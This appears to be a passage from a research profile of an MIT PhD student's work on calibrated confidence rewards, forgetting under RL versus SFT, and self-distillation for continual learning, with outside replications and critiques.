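Shenfeld's first paper with Mehul Damani, another MIT PhD student, was *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024), with Damani as first author. It describes a system trained to predict how much extra computation, such as generating more candidates for best-of-N, would improve the answer to each question. Giving more computation to the questions that benefit most cut the total by up to half with no loss of quality.

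In their next paper together, the model itself estimates how likely its answer is to be right. Damani and Isha Puri were joint first authors, and Shenfeld was fourth of seven. RL for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore earns as much as a well-founded answer, and admitting ignorance earns no more than a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence q between 0 and 1 with each answer, and used the reward

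$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. They call the method RLCR. A correct answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 with the same confidence but only −0.01 with a confidence of 0.1.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence q equals p, and the expected reward is then p². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right, rather than by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. Some other ways of scoring confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would receive an average reward of about −0.19, while a certainly wrong answer with zero confidence would receive 0.

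Damani and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They trained the model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table shows results on HotpotQA and on six data sets that they didn't use in training.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other data sets: accuracy | Other data sets: calibration error |
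|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL made calibration worse on the unfamiliar data sets, while RLCR roughly halved the base model's error to 0.21. That is still large, and Damani and colleagues note that the model may give high confidence to several contradictory answers. Asking an ordinary RL model to analyze its uncertainty before giving a confidence takes less compute than RLCR, but it only lowered the error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second model to judge the first one's answers worked much better, with an error of 0.07. RLCR's advantage over this method is therefore modest on familiar questions, though RLCR needs only one model.

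In April 2026, MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I'm not sure”* reported that the method improved calibration "with no loss in accuracy." This is nearly right, but the tables show small losses. Accuracy on HotpotQA was 0.9 percentage points lower than with ordinary RL. After training on mathematics, it was 0.2 points lower on mathematics and 1.6 points lower on other subjects.

Another version of the mathematics training began with SFT on 500 examples that included analyses of uncertainty. The resulting model had the lowest calibration error on both familiar and unfamiliar questions, but its accuracy on unfamiliar ones was 43.8%, compared with 47.8% for the base model. Damani and colleagues suggested that the SFT stage may have caused *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns something new.

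## Forgetting and self-distillation, 2025–2026

Because of catastrophic forgetting, a chatbot trained to use software tools may become worse at following instructions or writing code. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared how much models forget under RL and SFT. Shenfeld and Jyothish Pari, also in Agrawal's lab, contributed equally. The paper came out in September 2025, won an Outstanding Paper Award at a NeurIPS workshop that December and later appeared at ICLR.

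### RL's Razor

The experiments used Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open language model, and OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots. The language model learned to solve math problems, answer chemistry questions or use tools, and the robot model learned to pick up a can in simulation. RL and SFT used the same prompts. The RL algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depended only on success, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

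To measure forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot model on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. Scores on the unrelated tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved with RL, but they fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses.

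Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct solutions, and RL tends to find one close to the original model. They call this tendency RL's Razor. Suppose that any even digit is a correct answer, and the original model gives probability 0.6 to "2", 0.2 to "4" and 0.2 to odd digits. RL samples the model's own answers and reinforces the even ones. If it removes the odd digits and keeps the ratio of "2" to "4", "2" gets 0.75 and "4" gets 0.25. The KL divergence, with the new model first, is then ln(1/0.8) ≈ 0.22. SFT on examples that all have the answer "4" produces a model that always answers "4". This model is equally correct, but its divergence is ln(1/0.2) ≈ 1.61.

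Shenfeld and colleagues prove that discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives the closest distribution with no errors. They also prove that a basic form of RL converges to the closest fully correct policy. This second proof assumes idealized conditions that neural networks don't generally meet.

Their predictor of forgetting is the KL divergence in the opposite order, with the original model first, measured on the new task. It would be infinite for both models in the example, because neither ever gives an odd digit, but real networks assign some probability to every output. If the first model assigns 1% to odd digits, and the second assigns 1% to odd digits and 1% to "2", the divergence is about 0.43 for the first and 2.74 for the second.

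Training large models many times is expensive, so Shenfeld and his coauthors tested KL divergence as a predictor of forgetting most thoroughly on a small network. They trained it to label handwritten digits as any digit of the right parity, then checked how well it still recognized pictures of clothing. KL divergence predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.96, whichever training method they used. Calculating the divergence in the opposite direction gave 0.93, while measures of how far the weights had moved reached at most 0.58. In the language models R² was 0.71, and they attribute the lower value to noisy estimates.

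A further test provides stronger evidence than these correlations. For the digits, the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original model's answers. SFT on those "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than RL. RL is therefore not the only way to limit forgetting, and SFT can do better with the right examples, although nobody knows how to calculate them for most real tasks.

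Song Lai and colleagues had also found in 2025 that RL forgets less. According to Shenfeld and colleagues, Lai's team credited negative examples, because RL makes wrong answers less likely while SFT trains only on good ones. Shenfeld's team tested this by running four methods on the chemistry task. RL without negative examples behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO, an offline method with negative examples, behaved much like SFT. This is good evidence that on-policy data mattered more, though it comes from one task. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), by Wang, Zhao and colleagues, shares authors with Lai's paper. It describes Lai's explanation differently, as an implicit constraint that comes from reward-guided updates, which the four-way test doesn't rule out.

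Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why a larger divergence on a new task damages old abilities. They also did not test the largest models.

### A model as its own teacher

In the April 2026 interview with Deep Learning with Yacine, Shenfeld said that the paper couldn't just end by advising people to use RL, because that would waste every other kind of training signal. Many tasks come with expert demonstrations but no reward. Shenfeld wanted a method that could learn from demonstrations while staying on-policy.

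The solution relies on *in-context learning*, in which material in a model's prompt changes its behavior without changing its weights. One good example can be enough, but the effect disappears when the example is removed. *Self-distillation* makes the effect last by training the model, without extra information such as the example, to match the output distribution it has when given that information.

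Jonas Hübotter, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, had reached the same idea through his work on programming, where an error message gives much more information than a pass or fail. He and Shenfeld already knew each other from conferences. When they met at NeurIPS in December 2025 and showed each other their early work, they found they had the same formulation. They decided to collaborate, and each became a co-author of the other's paper.

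*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), the version of self-distillation for learning from demonstrations. *Continual learning* means adding new skills and knowledge without losing old ones. Shenfeld led the project, and Hübotter contributed significantly to the algorithm's design. The paper came out in January 2026, won a Best Paper Award at an ICLR workshop and appeared at ICML. A revised version followed in August.

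The same model plays two roles. As the student, it receives only a question x and writes an answer y. As the teacher, it also receives an expert's demonstration c, with an instruction to give a response of its own. The teacher doesn't have to write that response during training. Instead, it goes through the student's answer and gives a probability to every possible next token at each point. Training changes the student's weights to reduce

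$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x,c)\big)$$

where π_θ is the student and π(·|x, c) is the teacher. If the student makes a mistake halfway through, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there, like an expert correcting a car that has drifted towards the wall. In practice, the opposite order of KL divergence worked best at each token. The method is still on-policy, since the student writes the text. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

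SDFT is also a form of RL with a reward that nobody has to write:

$$r(y,x,c)=\log\frac{\pi(y|x,c)}{\pi_k(y|x)}$$

Here π_k is the current student. If the student assigns the right tool a probability of 0.2 and the teacher assigns it 0.8, choosing that tool gives a reward of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Choosing a wrong tool that the student assigns 0.7 and the teacher 0.1 gives about −1.95. The derivation assumes the teacher is close to the best policy the student could reach in one small RL step.

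Shenfeld and colleagues checked this assumption on tool use with Qwen 2.5 7B. The model solved 42% of the problems unaided and 100% with demonstrations. A perfect score is unsurprising when the demonstration answers the same question, but they also read 50 of the teacher's answers and found valid reasoning in all of them. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. TGRL's teacher also had extra information, but unlike SDFT, TGRL had a reward that could correct the student when copying the teacher led to mistakes.

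### What SDFT learned and kept

In the main experiment, one model learned tool use, science questions and medical questions in turn. With SFT, each skill declined quickly once training moved to the next, but with SDFT the model largely kept them. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this as "without performance regression", since Shenfeld told Deep Learning with Yacine that tool use dropped by around 10–15% when science training began.

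In another test, Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after its training data ended. Ordinary RL can hardly do this, because a model that has never read about an event won't guess the details and earn a reward. The researchers also asked indirect questions, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year. The original model scored zero throughout.

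| Method | All details correct | Correct, possibly incomplete | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 37% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 95% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 100% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% | 100% |

SDFT depends on how well the model learns from its prompt, which usually improves with size. On science questions, SDFT did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters but beat it by 4 percentage points at 7 billion and 7 points at 14 billion. Offline training on the same teacher's answers also beat ordinary SFT, but by less than SDFT did, so the teacher alone doesn't explain the gains. SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and took about four times as long. The student also sometimes picked up phrases like "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Ignoring the first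 few tokens during training mostly fixed this.

Independent results are more mixed. In *Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT)*, the AI company Thinking Machines describes testing its own version of the method on a newer model with 35 billion parameters. With SFT, training on tool use lowered the model's science score by 9 to 17 points, depending on the learning rate (the size of each update). With SDFT, the score changed by between −1 and +7. The company then trained the same models on science. At a middle learning rate, the SFT model kept all its skill at tool use and the SDFT model kept 94%. At the highest rate, the SFT model kept 12% and the SDFT model kept 52%.

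SDFT thus seems to tolerate a badly chosen learning rate better than SFT, but SFT can retain just as much with a well-chosen one. This matters for the original comparison because Shenfeld and colleagues chose each baseline's reported settings by its score on the new task. When Thinking Machines ran the original code on Qwen 2.5 7B, SDFT showed no advantage in retention. After tool-use training, SFT scored 36.9% on science, while four versions of SDFT scored between 33.3% and 36.7%.

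### Learning from feedback and conversations

Hübotter, Frederike Lübeck and nine colleagues, including Shenfeld, applied the same idea to RL in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Their method, SDPO, gives the teacher a successful attempt at the same problem or feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message. If a program should list the numbers below n but the model writes "n + 1" as the limit, GRPO makes the whole answer less likely, while SDPO mostly lowers the probability of the plus sign.

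Thomas Kleine Buening led a third paper, also with Shenfeld and Hübotter, on learning from ordinary conversations. The teacher gets the user's next message as extra information, so a reply like "I said yes or no only" shows which parts of the previous answer to change. In *Rethinking Post-Training with Self-Distillation*, Hübotter (2026) describes training on about 14,000 real conversations. According to the interview, this improved an 8-billion-parameter model on tests of alignment, reasoning and creative writing. The method can also adapt a model to one user, without the questionnaire that PReF needed.

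Companies took up self-distillation quickly. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor used it to train its 2026 coding model. For example, when the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint listing the available tools, then trains the model to match its hinted predictions without seeing the hint. Cursor applies this training only at the faulty step, alongside ordinary RL. The mechanism is the same as in SDFT and SDPO, but the post doesn't say that Cursor used either one exactly. Third-party notes, *Composer 2.5 Recipe → Replication Framework* (2026), list both papers among those that Cursor cites.

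Hugging Face has added both methods to TRL, its open-source library for post-training. Hugging Face's *SDFT* page credits Shenfeld and his three co-authors. Self-distillation is not yet the usual method, however. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading labs train separate experts in areas such as mathematics and programming, then distill them into one model.

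### Objections

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that self-distillation can seriously harm mathematical reasoning. Reasoning models often write "wait" or "hmm" before checking a step or trying another approach. A teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs to do this. On 100 problems, giving one model the solutions cut its average answer from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900, and the number of such words from 183 to 9. A student trained to match this teacher learns to sound confident even though it doesn't have the solution.

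Kim and colleagues tested the effect on training with SDPO. One model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. Giving the teacher solutions without the reasoning behind them reduced the drop but didn't eliminate it. In chemistry, SDPO made answers shorter and better. They suggest that confident, brief reasoning works when the tasks are similar, but harms performance on varied or unfamiliar problems.

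SDFT did better in its own test with a reasoning model. Training on medical questions raised the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 43.7% and shortened its average answer only from 4,612 to 4,180 tokens. The demonstrations contained no written reasoning, so the teacher had less to copy, which fits Kim's finding that less informative prompts do less harm. But medical questions are a fairly narrow task, so the result is weak evidence of how SDFT would perform in competition mathematics.

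Wang and colleagues challenged the claim that self-distillation prevents forgetting. They trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO learned faster at first, reaching 56.4% in mathematics against GRPO's 44.7%. By the end of training, its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, close to the original model's 32.7%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, below the original model's 48.9%. A version of SDPO that updated its teacher to match the student more quickly collapsed completely. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

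Wang and colleagues use RL's Razor to explain the problem with SDPO. Although the student trains on its own outputs, the teacher determines what it learns to write. In the digit example, a demonstration that says "4" might lead the teacher to give "2" a probability of 0.3 and "4" a probability of 0.7. Both answers are correct, but the divergence from the original model is about 0.67 instead of 0.22. They prove that the excess, here 0.45, equals the divergence between the teacher and the closest policy that succeeds equally often. *iSDFT* (2026) makes a related argument that SDFT favors learning over retention because it trains the student to match the teacher fully.

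These results conflict with *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, which reported that SDPO balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO. That comparison used only one programming benchmark for training, and the average scores on other tasks were close, at 42.4% and 41.8%. SDPO also beat GRPO on most tests when Wang and colleagues trained on programming alone, so the damage seems to build up over a sequence of tasks.

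Wang and colleagues did not test SDFT, and the SDFT paper doesn't compare SDFT's forgetting with RL's. SDFT could well forget less than SFT and more than RL. But Wang and colleagues' results weaken Shenfeld's April prediction that SDFT would keep accumulating skills over a long series of tasks. Shenfeld reasoned that RL had done so in work by Nvidia and that both methods are on-policy. SDPO is on-policy too, but it failed over four tasks. In the revised paper's limitations section, Shenfeld and colleagues accept that SDFT still causes some forgetting, but they don't discuss either criticism.

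### Shenfeld's views on continual learning

Shenfeld told Deep Learning with Yacine that self-distillation works poorly with weak models, such as one with 350 million parameters. Shenfeld's group at MIT also tried it on robot models, where Shenfeld said it "just doesn't work" because these models learn too little from their prompts, although even simple RL improves them considerably. Shenfeld also sees little reason to use self-distillation where a model already succeeds about half the time and only needs to become more consistent. The SDFT paper adds that self-distillation is poorly suited to changing a model's whole way of answering, for example by teaching it to reason step by step.

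Shenfeld's main argument for continual learning is that deployed models produce an enormous amount of unused data. Shenfeld cited a figure of about three billion chatbot messages a day and called it a waste not to learn from them. These data arrive a little at a time, so a model has to improve every day without losing what it could do the day before. The same is true of a personal assistant, because its user mentions new preferences as they come up. Shenfeld also argued that models are now capable enough to guide their own training, and expected self-distillation to improve as in-context learning does.

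The problem that interested Shenfeld most was sample efficiency, meaning how much a model can learn from very little data. One sentence in a prompt can change a model's behavior at once, but each step of gradient descent, the standard way to update weights, changes it only slightly. Shenfeld's deliberately silly example was a user who tells a model never to use the letter F. Ideally, a single update would make the model stop for good without harming anything else. In April 2026, Shenfeld was working on this problem and hoped the leading labs would test self-distillation at a scale universities can't afford.
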